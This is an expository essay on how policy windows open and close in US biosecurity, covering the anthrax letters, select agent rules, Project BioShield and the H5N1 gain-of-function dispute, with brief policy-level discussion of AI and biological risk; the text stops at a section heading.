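# Policy windows in biosecurity and AI: how government interest in biological risk opens and closes, and how advocates use it

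## What a policy window is

A policy window is a limited period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, so that a government can act. The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US federal government takes up some subjects and not others. The book draws on more than 240 interviews, mostly with people who worked on health and transport policy. Researchers have since applied the idea in at least 65 countries.

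The idea of a policy window suits biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate or accidental spread of dangerous microbes and to limit the damage when prevention fails. Government interest has come in bursts, though the underlying risk has not. The United States turned to biological risk after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and news offices in 2001, again after later outbreaks and disputes over laboratory research, and again from 2023, when officials began to worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might help people make biological weapons.

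### Three streams and their coupling

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, developing options and choosing one as separate processes, which he called streams, rather than as steps officials take in sequence. The processes can happen in any order because attention can shift to a new subject and away again quickly, while a serious proposal takes years to develop. Someone who starts drafting when the attention arrives will usually finish too late.

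The problem stream holds the conditions that people think government should do something about. Many bad conditions never enter it. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, list three things that can move a condition into it: a worsening indicator, such as a rising crime rate; a focusing event, which is sudden and visible, such as an attack or an accident; and feedback from existing programs. Someone, whom the literature calls a problem broker, still has to persuade policymakers that the condition is a problem. Nobody publishes a monthly count of attacks that nearly happened, so biosecurity advocates have few indicators to point to and depend on events, or on arguments about events that have not occurred.

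The policy stream contains proposals. Civil servants, congressional staff, academics and interest groups circulate, criticize and trim ideas, a process Kingdon called softening up. An idea is more likely to survive if it looks technically feasible, fits specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and might win over the public and elected politicians. The politics stream covers elections, turnover in office, the balance of parties in the legislature, pressure from interest groups, and the "national mood", Kingdon's term for what politicians believe public opinion to be.

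Coupling means joining a ready proposal to a problem that has attention and to a politician willing to act. Kingdon attributed this work to policy entrepreneurs, people who put time, money and reputation into getting a proposal adopted. An entrepreneur often has the proposal first and then looks for a problem it fits. This can look opportunistic, but proposals take so long that it is hard to see how else it could work. *Assessing agricultural gene editing regulation in Latin America*, a study of how countries came to regulate edited crops, also counts organizations as entrepreneurs. Companies may be unusually strong in this role in AI policy. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology firms work in all three streams at once, since they can highlight some issues over others, present their own platforms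 as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research.

Success in one area can also open a window in a related one. Kingdon called this spillover, and his main example was transport. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, advocates of trucking deregulation had a precedent, a tested argument and a coalition to copy, and Congress passed a trucking law in 1980.

### Windows on a schedule and windows by surprise

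Some windows open on known dates, while others open because of unexpected events such as an airliner crash or a surprise election result. Kingdon wrote that in either case "open windows are small and scarce". *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett 1998) sorted the windows in Kingdon's book into four types, by whether they begin in politics or with a problem and by how far fixed procedures govern them. The table illustrates these types with examples from American government.

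| Type of window | What opens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine political | A fixed procedure | An election, the annual budget, a law with an expiry date |
| Discretionary political | The choice of a particular politician | A president orders a review of laboratory safety |
| Spillover problem | A related issue that already has attention | A rule on DNA orders joins a debate about AI |
| Random problem | An event nobody scheduled | An attack, an outbreak, a laboratory accident |

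Howlett uses "spillover" a little more broadly than Kingdon does. In Howlett's scheme, the first issue does not have to have succeeded, as long as its window is open and a related issue can be taken up along with it.

He expected the types of window with the most fixed procedures to occur most often, and he tested the general claim that windows open regularly on Canadian data. He counted mentions of six issues in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992 and applied spectral analysis, a technique that breaks a series of numbers into regular waves. Random openings would have produced a nearly flat line, but all six issues showed fairly strong cycles. Mentions of acid rain followed yearly and half-yearly cycles, and mentions of capital punishment followed cycles of thirty months and five months. This partly supports Kingdon's view that much of the agenda follows a timetable. However, mentions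 in parliament show attention rather than readiness to act, and parliament's calendar of sittings and breaks will give almost any subject some rhythm.

For American advocates, the most useful scheduled window is the must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill, because members of Congress can attach other proposals to legislation that has to pass. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how people rush to add their own proposals to a large bill when it looks likely to succeed. Elections are harder to classify because the date is known years ahead but the result isn't, so advocates can prepare for a change of government but don't know who will take office.

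### Why windows close

Kingdon gave five reasons why policy windows close. People may think they have dealt with the problem once a legislature passes a law or an agency issues a rule, so officials turn to other things whether or not the measure works. People may also try to get action, fail, and become unwilling to spend more effort on it. The event that opened the window may fade from view. If the window opened because a particular person held an office, that person may leave. And sometimes nobody has a proposal ready.

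Why a window closed matters a good deal to later advocates. If it closed because a law passed, there is now a law to amend, fund and enforce, but officials who would rather not return to the subject can cite that law as a reason not to. If it closed because a sponsor left, the proposal itself may be as viable as before, and the advocate has to find another sponsor. A failed attempt is harder to recover from, because the people who would have to try again remember the first time.

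Kingdon's five headings may not cover every reason a window closes. *Developing recommendations to improve the quality of diabetes care in Ireland*, a case study based partly on interviews with those involved, attributes the closing of one window to a recession and a reorganization. By the time an advisory group had finished its recommendations, health budgets were shrinking and the health service had frozen recruitment. Shortage of money does not fit neatly under any of the five headings, but it could well decide whether measures that need funding every year succeed. The reorganization created a new directorate, which helped to close the first window but also gave the diabetes advocates a second. They used it to propose a national program with its own head.

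### Events, fading attention and long stability

Kingdon's account needs filling out in three places: what an event can do, how public interest declines, and why so little changes between windows.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied disasters, took up the first of these in *After Disaster* (1997). He used "focusing event" strictly, to mean an event that is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. As Signé reports, Birkland found that even such events do not open windows automatically. Much depends on whether the public already takes an interest in the field, whether the cause and the harm are clear, and whether organized groups are ready to use the event. Kingdon had made a similar point when he wrote that an event works best if it reinforces a problem "already in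 the back of people's minds". He also thought the effect would be brief without firmer evidence, a qualification that *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, includes in its summary of his framework. An AI product launch or an alarming test result is a doubtful fit for Birkland's definition because, although it can draw a great deal of attention, it has no victims.

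"Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on environmental politics by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then declines. In the first stage, the problem exists but only specialists care. In the second, an event alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realize how much a solution would require, and that some of them benefit from the present arrangement. Interest declines in the fourth stage, partly from discouragement and partly from boredom, and in the fifth the issue gets only occasional attention. Downs added that the institutions and programs created during the period of enthusiasm usually outlive it. If he was right, how long interest lasts is a poor measure of what it achieves.

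Public attention may in any case have little influence on AI policy. A study by Schiff (2024), which Signé summarizes, found that social media attention to AI precedes attention from American policymakers when the discussion is about economics, but not when it is about ethics. It is unclear which pattern a warning about biological weapons would follow.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focused more on the long periods when policy barely changes. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that these periods last while a small group of agencies, committees and interests holds a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. The monopoly breaks when new actors move the issue to a different venue, such as from an agency to Congress or from the federal government to a state, and policy can then change quickly. They called this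 pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Whatever the government adopts during the rapid change may become the next stable arrangement, with its own defenders, so a badly designed rule can last as long as a good one.

The three theories also differ on what to look for when a window closes. A reader of Downs would look for the moment when the public realized how much solving the problem would require, while a reader of Baumgartner and Jones would look at who had taken control of the issue by the end. Kingdon's list of causes is the broadest, and the only one that allows for bad luck alone, such as the departure of one official, to close a window.

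### Seeing a window before it has closed

The main objection to the framework is that analysts identify windows in hindsight. After Congress passes a law, a researcher goes through the preceding months and finds a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. But a law can hardly pass without all three, and if its passage is the only evidence for the window, the window does not explain the law. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. That may be true, but unused windows are hard to count because they leave little evidence.

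Research on the framework gives the objection some support. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, identified 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that engaged seriously with the framework, but they also repeat an earlier review's complaint that its users "do not all share the same definition of concepts". Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, warn against mistaking a metaphor for a model, and ask what happens to the streams once an issue has reached the agenda. It is also doubtful that the streams are independent. Cairney and Zahariadis concede that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists, in which case the policy stream influences the problem stream. Herweg and colleagues treat independence as a conceptual device that need not hold in every case.

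Supporters have responded by making the framework more specific. Herweg and colleagues argue that a problem window opens when the problem appears to threaten the government's re-election, a condition observers can look for in advance. They also separate getting onto the agenda from getting a decision. Reaching the agenda opens a "decision window", in which a politician has to assemble a majority through concessions and package deals. Øvald (2024), again according to Signé, revised this scheme, arguing that the first stage produces commitments rather than finished proposals. This revision is useful to anyone following biosecurity, because a public commitment and a binding rule can be hard to tell apart in the first weeks.

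None of this fully answers the objection. A better test is to look for signs that an observer could have recorded at the time, without knowing how things would turn out. Five are available for most American cases:

- Hearings. A congressional committee has limited time, and a hearing shows that its chair spent some on the subject. It commits nobody to anything.
- Bills. Introducing one is cheap. Sponsors from both parties, a committee vote or a place in a must-pass bill mean considerably more.
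- Money. Congress can authorize a program without paying for it, so the figure to look for is the appropriation, which lets an agency spend.
- Deadlines. An order that gives a named agency ninety days to produce a rule is stronger than one that asks agencies to consider the matter, and anyone can check on the ninety-first day whether the agency complied.
- Officials assigned. Someone has the subject as a job, with staff.

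The same signs can show a window closing, when hearings stop, deadlines pass without comment and a post stays empty. They also allow the framework to be shown wrong. If several signs appeared and nothing was adopted, that is a missed window and needs explaining. The idea of a window does little to explain a major measure that passed without any of these signs beforehand. The signs are biased toward public activity, especially in Congress, and will miss a rule that a few officials drafted in private.

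### Terms from biology, AI and American law

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease. United States law controls the possession and transfer of certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is ordinary biology, and the policy dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between mammals.

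Laboratories commonly order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence, the string of letters that describes the molecule. In synthesis screening, the company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens, checks who the customer is, and tries to establish that they have a legitimate use for the DNA. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside seller reviews each order, though the manufacturer can build a check into the machine.

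People often confuse two kinds of AI system in these debates. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which learns mainly from text. It can explain a published method, suggest why an experiment failed, or help a beginner to plan, so it could give useful knowledge to someone with bad intentions. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, to predict or design molecules or genomes. Someone still has to make and test what it designs, and a person without training would struggle to use the tool well. The main fear about chatbots is therefore that they could let more people do what specialists can already do, while the fear about design tools is that they could let specialists do something new.

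The safeguards differ accordingly. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can train it to refuse certain questions and can watch for suspicious use, but many design tools come from academic groups that publish them for anyone to download. Design tools also complicate synthesis screening, because a newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on a list of known threats. The distinction between the two kinds of system is blurring, because a chatbot that can operate other software can run a design tool for its user.

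Uplift is the added ability a person gains from an AI system compared with other available help, such as the internet. A chatbot that correctly answers a dangerous question provides no uplift on that question if a search engine would have done as well.

An act of Congress stays in force until it expires, Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it by signing another order. Agencies also publish guidance, which is often voluntary, though the government can make compliance a condition of research grants.

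### Two meanings of "the window is closing"

People who warn that the window is closing may mean that attention is fading, for example because a bill's sponsor is about to retire, an outbreak has left the news, or an election is near. The evidence that a window is closing in this political sense is the kind described above: hearings, bills, money, deadlines and staff.

They may instead mean that a safeguard that would work today will not work in a few years, even if the government adopts it, because technical capabilities are advancing too fast. The standard example is DNA synthesis screening, which works best while most people who want DNA have to buy it from a company. It would protect less if benchtop synthesizers without built-in checks became common. The problem is starker for downloadable AI models, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the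 trained system, no later rule can recall the copies. Evidence that a window is closing in this technical sense has to come from laboratories, markets and tests of AI systems, not from the mood in Congress.

The political and technical windows can move in opposite directions. Rapid progress in AI may alarm politicians and so open the political window while the technical one narrows. A disaster is the extreme case, since political will may be greatest just after the safeguard would have been most useful. Politicians may also lose interest while there is still ample technical time, which gives an advocate reason to wait for a better opportunity rather than accept a weak rule in a hurry. The speed of AI development is a reason for Congress to act quickly, but it does not show whether Congress can act this year or will still be able to next year.

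Political and technical windows also differ in whether they can reopen. Kingdon in effect advised advocates who miss a political window to wait for another. A technical window may not reopen, but it rarely closes all at once. Even if some buyers had their own DNA synthesizers, screening by DNA companies would still stop those who didn't.

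## The anthrax letters of 2001 and the rules and money that followed

### Salad bars and mail-order plague

The biological attack that made the most people ill in the United States led to almost no new policy. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, put salmonella in the salad bars of ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles. They hoped to make so many voters sick that their candidates would win a county election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), an account by epidemiologists, appeared in a medical journal thirteen years after the attack.

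A case in which nobody fell ill led to a federal law within a year. In May 1995 police in Ohio arrested Larry Wayne Harris, who had bought $300 worth of plague bacteria by mail. Harris was an inspector for a food-testing company, and the Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* reported that he had used the company's certification without permission and had falsely claimed to own a laboratory. An FBI official later described the case to a House subcommittee, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999). The supplier grew suspicious when Harris telephoned about his order, and officers found three vials in his glove compartment. He said he was writing a training manual for the Aryan Nations, a white-supremacist group. Possessing plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud for misusing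 a laboratory's registration number.

In April 1996, Congress enacted Senator Orrin Hatch's bill on biological agents as part of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, a much larger response to the bombings in New York and Oklahoma City. The act required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 15, 1997, any laboratory that sent or received a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

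Congress probably acted on Harris's case and not the other mainly because Harris had exposed a specific gap in the law, which Congress could fix in one section of a bill. According to the National Select Agent Registry, laboratories and individuals who transferred pathogens at the time needed no license or registration, and nobody had to report a transfer. Timing is also part of the explanation, since Harris was arrested two months after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that had also tried to make biological weapons, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Hatch also had a large bill to attach his own to. The number of victims clearly does not explain why Congress treated the two cases differently.

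The Oregon attack exposed no such gap. Poisoning people's food was already a crime. A Justice Department official told the 1999 hearing that CDC had left salmonella off its list because hospital laboratories handle it every day and because it is not highly lethal. The rule that followed Harris's arrest would therefore not have applied to the Oregon group. The attack also did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which requires the public and officials to learn of a sudden event at the same moment, because an outbreak of food poisoning looks like an accident at first.

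### Proposals without an event

Critics soon found gaps in the transfer rule. It did not cover people who already had a listed agent or who grew one from a natural source, and laboratories had no duty to report a theft. Fred Upton, the Michigan Republican who chaired the 1999 hearing, said that about 120 facilities had registered, although the government had expected 200 to 300. He suspected that many others were ignoring the rule, which was hard to enforce unless someone caught a laboratory sending or receiving an agent. CDC had inspected roughly a dozen facilities and stopped work on a dangerous agent at one.

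The Justice Department wanted to control possession as well as transfer. Attorney General Janet Reno told senators in April 1998 that possessing a biological agent was not a federal crime unless prosecutors could prove that the owner meant to use it as a weapon. Her department worked on a proposal with HHS over the next year, and President Clinton announced it in May 1999 as part of a crime bill. The proposal would have made it a crime to possess an agent without a peaceful purpose, to hold a listed agent without registering, or to handle agents recklessly. It would also have barred certain people from possessing listed agents.

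The FBI gave examples of why this mattered. In one case, police arrested Thomas Leahy in 1997 for shooting his stepson and found a makeshift laboratory in his basement, where he had made the poison ricin. Prosecutors struggled to show that he intended the ricin as a weapon. He pleaded guilty only after they found that he had mixed a nicotine compound with a solvent and put the mixture in a spray bottle.

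The rules met serious opposition, much of it about who would enforce them. Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's senior Democrat at the hearing, asked whether the government meant to guard every disease laboratory like a nuclear weapons site, and who would pay. Henry Waxman, another Democrat, feared that inspection duties would damage CDC's relations with the researchers it relied on. CDC did not want the job either, and Stupak said someone had removed its objections from its written testimony the day before the hearing. The administration had still not decided which agency would keep the register.

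Nothing came of the proposal for more than two years. The U.S. Code lists no amendments to the main biological weapons offense between April 1996 and October 26, 2001. By the test in the previous section this was a missed window, since there had been hearings, a presidential announcement and officials working on a text. The quarrel over enforcement may be enough to explain the failure, although Congress also had no recent attack to respond to. Several members at the hearing said they wanted to settle the matter calmly for that reason. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, warned against having to come up with a "72-hour solution" after an attack.

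Advocates of better medical preparation had more success. D. A. Henderson, who had led the global campaign to eradicate smallpox and then ran a biodefense center at Johns Hopkins University, told senators in 1999 that the country was less prepared for biological weapons than for any other weapon of mass destruction. By then Congress had already paid for a national stockpile of medicines. In 2000 it passed the Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act, sponsored by Senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy, which authorized $50 million for state and local health departments. Grants were easier to agree on than new criminal offenses and inspections because the people affected wanted them.

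### The letters and the 2002 act

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news offices and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Congress was already working on bioterrorism because of the September 11 attacks. *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act (P.L. 107-188)* (Redhead, Vogt and Tiemann, 2002) lists ten Senate bills on biological terrorism introduced between October 3 and November 8. Senator John Edwards introduced the earliest the day before officials announced the first anthrax case. The letters widened a window that was already open, and it is hard to know how much Congress would have done without them.

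The first new rules covered possession of biological agents. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on October 26, three weeks after the first death, made it a crime to have an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. It also barred some people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from having listed agents. The Clinton administration had proposed both measures in 1999.

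The larger law took eight months. On November 15 Frist and Kennedy introduced a bill that drew on the other Senate proposals, and the House passed its own version on December 12, 418 to 2. The two chambers then negotiated until May 2002, when the House approved the final text 425 to 1 and the Senate 98 to 0. Bush signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act on June 12. The response was almost entirely domestic, as talks on an inspection system for the germ-weapons treaty had broken down in July 2001 over American objections.

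| Measure | Before October 2001 | What Congress then did |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of possession without a peaceful purpose | Clinton administration proposal, May 1999 | USA PATRIOT Act, October 2001 |
| Registration of everyone holding listed agents | Part of the same proposal | 2002 act |
| Grants to state and local health departments | $50 million authorized for fiscal 2001 | $1.08 billion authorized for fiscal 2003 |
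| National stockpile of medicines | Under CDC management since 1999 | $640 million authorized for fiscal 2002 |
| Guaranteed purchases of new vaccines and drugs | No program | Project BioShield, 2004 |

Most of this was therefore older policy with far more money authorized for it. The authorization for state and local grants rose more than twentyfold. The 2002 act authorized a total of up to about $2.4 billion for its first year and $2 billion for its second, including $509 million for smallpox vaccine, but it did not appropriate the money.

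Members of Congress also added grants for public defibrillators and protections for water supplies to the bill. They used it to renew the fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. The authority to collect those fees was due to expire on September 30, 2002, which gave Congress a separate reason to pass the bill by then.

The new controls on select agents extended the rule that followed Harris's arrest. HHS would now register everyone who possessed or used a listed agent that threatens people, as well as those who transferred one, and would set safety and security standards. The Department of Agriculture would do the same for agents that threaten crops and livestock. Laboratories also had to submit the names of staff with access to listed agents so the Justice Department could check their backgrounds. The Department of Agriculture published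 its first list on August 12, 2002, two months after Bush signed the act, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). The main regulations took effect in February 2003. Agencies could move this fast partly because Congress carried over the regulations HHS had written under the 1996 act.

### Project BioShield

The 2002 act paid for medicines that already existed. Companies had little reason to develop new ones against anthrax or smallpox, because without an attack the government would be the only large customer, and it might decide not to buy. Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003 to address this, and Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004 with $5.6 billion to spend over ten years.

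*Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how purchases worked. The Department of Homeland Security first had to find that an agent was a material threat to the country. It and HHS then recommended a purchase, which the president had to approve. HHS could sign a contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed, but it would pay only on delivery. A company with a contract therefore had a buyer, but it still bore the risk that its product would fail, which is common in vaccine development.

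HHS awarded the first and largest contract in November 2004 to VaxGen, a small biotechnology company in California. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, with the first 25 million due within two years. The existing vaccine required six doses over eighteen months, and officials hoped that three doses of the new one would be enough. But VaxGen had not finished the work under its earlier HHS development contracts. It had not completed the trials that would determine the dose, and it had not shown that the vaccine would stay stable in storage.

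HHS officials told GAO that they had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success. A VaxGen official said the company had put the chance at 10 to 15 percent. VaxGen signed anyway, hoping the government would be flexible about deadlines, and HHS did extend them by two years. But the vaccine kept breaking down in storage, key scientists left, and the company had few ways to raise more money. FDA's requirements for using an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency were also unclear when VaxGen signed. In November 2006 FDA stopped the next trial from starting, and in December HHS canceled the contract. Miller estimated in *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract* that the cancellation would delay the new stockpile by at least three years.

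Haste seems to have caused much of the damage. Officials told GAO they felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. By then three years had passed since the letters, and the government's own development officials thought it was too early to buy it. Because HHS paid only on delivery, it owed nothing for doses it never received, but a small company had to pay for the riskiest part of the work. As a stopgap, HHS bought millions of doses of the old vaccine, and GAO warned that more than $100 million worth a year could expire unused.

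### BARDA and the shift to all hazards

Congress had begun to repair BioShield before the contract collapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)* lists six bills introduced in 2005 and 2006 to improve the program. Senator Richard Burr, who had introduced two of them, also sponsored a bill to renew the grants and other programs in the 2002 act, many of which were about to expire. In December 2006 Congress attached BioShield provisions to Burr's renewal bill and passed it. Bush signed it on December 19, and CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reported that HHS canceled VaxGen's contract the same day.

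The law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in HHS that could pay directly for the expensive middle stage between laboratory research and a finished product. It also let HHS pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract as a company reached agreed milestones, and the company could keep the money if the product failed. Both changes addressed the weakness that had just ruined the VaxGen purchase.

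The anthrax letters played a smaller part in BARDA's creation than its purpose might suggest. Congress wrote the 2006 law after Hurricane Katrina exposed confusion in the federal medical response, and while a dangerous bird flu was spreading in Asia and Europe. Members had also heard several years of complaints about BioShield. Herweg and colleagues count such feedback from existing programs as one route into the problem stream. The expiry dates gave members a deadline. An advocate who had concluded in 2004 that the anthrax window was closed would have missed the chance to correct BioShield, the largest program to come out of it.

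It is hard to say exactly when the original window closed. Congress had passed major laws in 2001, 2002 and 2004, so members could reasonably think they had dealt with the problem, and by 2005 they were more worried about a hurricane and influenza. Money was also tightening, and for fiscal 2007 Congress authorized $824 million for the state and local health grants, about a quarter less than for 2003.

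### What lasted, and the cost to laboratories

The select agent rules have lasted longest with the least help from Congress, because an agency can keep enforcing a regulation without a new vote. The stockpile and BARDA also survived, but they need money, and Congress later let parts of the preparedness law lapse. HHS also kept a senior official in charge of health emergencies. The 2002 act created that post, and in 2006 Congress strengthened it and made it subject to Senate confirmation.

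The state grants are harder to judge. Congress provided about $7 billion for state and hospital preparedness between fiscal 2002 and early 2007, but HHS did not publish comprehensive information on how well states were meeting the program's objectives. The Congressional Research Service suggested that security concerns were the reason. In 2006 Congress ordered HHS to publish some results and allowed the department to withhold money from states that fell short.

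The rules brought laboratories paperwork and expense from the beginning. Under the 1997 rule, CDC could inspect a site before registering it and would charge a fee, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *New Federal Provisions to Regulate Hazardous Substances*. The 2003 rules added security requirements and staff checks, and applied to laboratories that never shipped anything. At the 1999 hearing, Stupak had asked whether some laboratories would drop the work because it was too burdensome. Gene Green, a Texas Democrat, had asked whether background checks would hold up the foreign students who handled these agents at universities. Both men were asking about rules that did not yet exist, so their questions are not evidence of how much research the rules eventually prevented.

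The government eventually accepted that the controls were too uniform. In 2010 President Obama ordered a review to rank the agents by risk and consider shortening the list. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, the resulting rule of October 2012 removed some agents and kept the strictest security for a top tier, those most likely to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage if misused. This correction took almost ten years, though scientists could have suggested it in 2002. The criminal law also needed clarifying, and a 2019 U.S. House of Representatives report accompanied a bill to specify which agents certain people were banned from possessing.

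### Leitenberg's charge of exaggeration

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, thought much of this effort rested on a false picture of the threat. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph for the US Army War College, he argued that for a decade people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of biological terrorism. His main target was the kind of claim Frist, by then Senate majority leader, made in January 2005, when he called biological weapons the greatest existential threat in the world and predicted an "inevitable" attack within ten years. Frist also wanted a research effort larger than the Manhattan Project, according to a review of an earlier book by Leitenberg in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

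Leitenberg's evidence was mostly about what terrorists had managed to do. Aum Shinrikyo had money and four years, but it never obtained a virulent strain. Al-Qaida had apparently not begun laboratory work by the time American forces reached its sites in Afghanistan. Yet government exercises repeatedly assumed that terrorists could spread plague or smallpox through the air, which he considered far beyond the ability of any known group. He added that official estimates of the number of countries with biological weapons programs had fallen from a peak of thirteen. In the monograph's foreword, the director of the institute that published it wrote that the government had committed almost $30 billion in four years with virtually no analysis of the threat. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) called the work a "much-needed antidote".

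He also compared bioterrorism with ordinary disease, noting that influenza alone killed about 36,000 Americans in an average year, while the anthrax letters had killed five people. The usual reply is that past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe. Upton and Louis Freeh, the FBI director, had both made this argument before 2001, calling a biological attack unlikely but potentially catastrophic. Tom Bliley, who chaired the full House committee, added that terrorists' technical ability was likely to grow.

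The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on numbers that nobody had. If an attack that would kill a million Americans had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, well below influenza's. At 4 percent, it would be higher than influenza's. Without an estimate of the probability, the same argument could justify almost any budget, so Leitenberg's complaint about missing threat analysis seems to be his strongest. His word "deliberately" is harder to defend, because Frist may well have believed his prediction, even though it was wrong if he meant an attack with mass casualties.

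Leitenberg admitted that the letters did not fit his account easily, because the sender had produced high-quality spores. He wrote that nobody could judge what the letters implied about terrorists until investigators had identified the sender and ruled out a link to the American biodefense program. The FBI closed the case in 2010, having concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attack that persuaded Congress to prepare for terrorists is little evidence of what terrorists can do. It does support tighter control of laboratories, though registration and a criminal record check might not have stopped a trusted employee with legitimate access.

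Supporters of the spending had another reply, which did not depend on the probability of an attack. Redhead and colleagues pointed out that stronger public health services also protect people from natural outbreaks. Leitenberg himself regarded pandemic influenza as a far more serious danger than an attack, and disease surveillance and hospital planning would help against it. The argument is much weaker for stockpiles of anthrax and smallpox vaccine, which have little use unless someone attacks.

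## Risky virus experiments: from the 2011 bird-flu papers to the 2026 funding policy

The select agent rules that Congress expanded after the anthrax letters control who may hold dangerous pathogens. They mostly let scientists and their funders decide which experiments are worth doing. Those decisions became a political issue in late 2011, when two research teams announced that they had altered a bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals.

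### The bird-flu papers

The H5N1 influenza virus kills poultry in large numbers and sometimes infects people who handle birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Each produced a modified virus that spread between ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had supported both projects.

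A virus that kept H5N1's death rate and spread as easily as seasonal flu could cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918. Governments feared that a laboratory worker might catch the virus and carry it outside, and that someone might use the published papers as instructions. Nobody could test the new viruses on people, so it was unclear how dangerous they were. Doctors may have missed mild H5N1 infections, which would make the death rate look too high, and the ferrets that caught the modified viruses through the air did not die.

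Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious-disease institute, defended the experiments by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists had to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, not from bird flu. One pandemic from another family of viruses does not make knowledge of H5N1 useless, but the complaint about timing is harder to answer, because the government commissioned a full risk assessment only after the dispute had begun.

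### From publication to funding

The dispute was at first about publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to such experiments. They meant it to last sixty days, but it continued until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

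The attempt to censor the papers failed within months. Officials had no workable way to give the full details only to scientists who needed them, and a World Health Organization meeting in February favored full publication. In March the advisory board considered revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

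Meanwhile, on March 29, 2012, the government published a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning work with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could easily misuse. Federal agencies had to review any project they funded that involved one of fifteen listed agents and could have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Policymakers adapted the seven effects from a list that a National Academies committee had published in 2004. That list had drawn little response until the ferret studies gave officials a reason to use it. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to review such work too.

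The new rules probably helped close this window, since officials could now say they had a policy. But the agencies that paid for the research also judged its risks. At NIH, people who had publicly defended the ferret studies were responsible for reviewing similar ones.

### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

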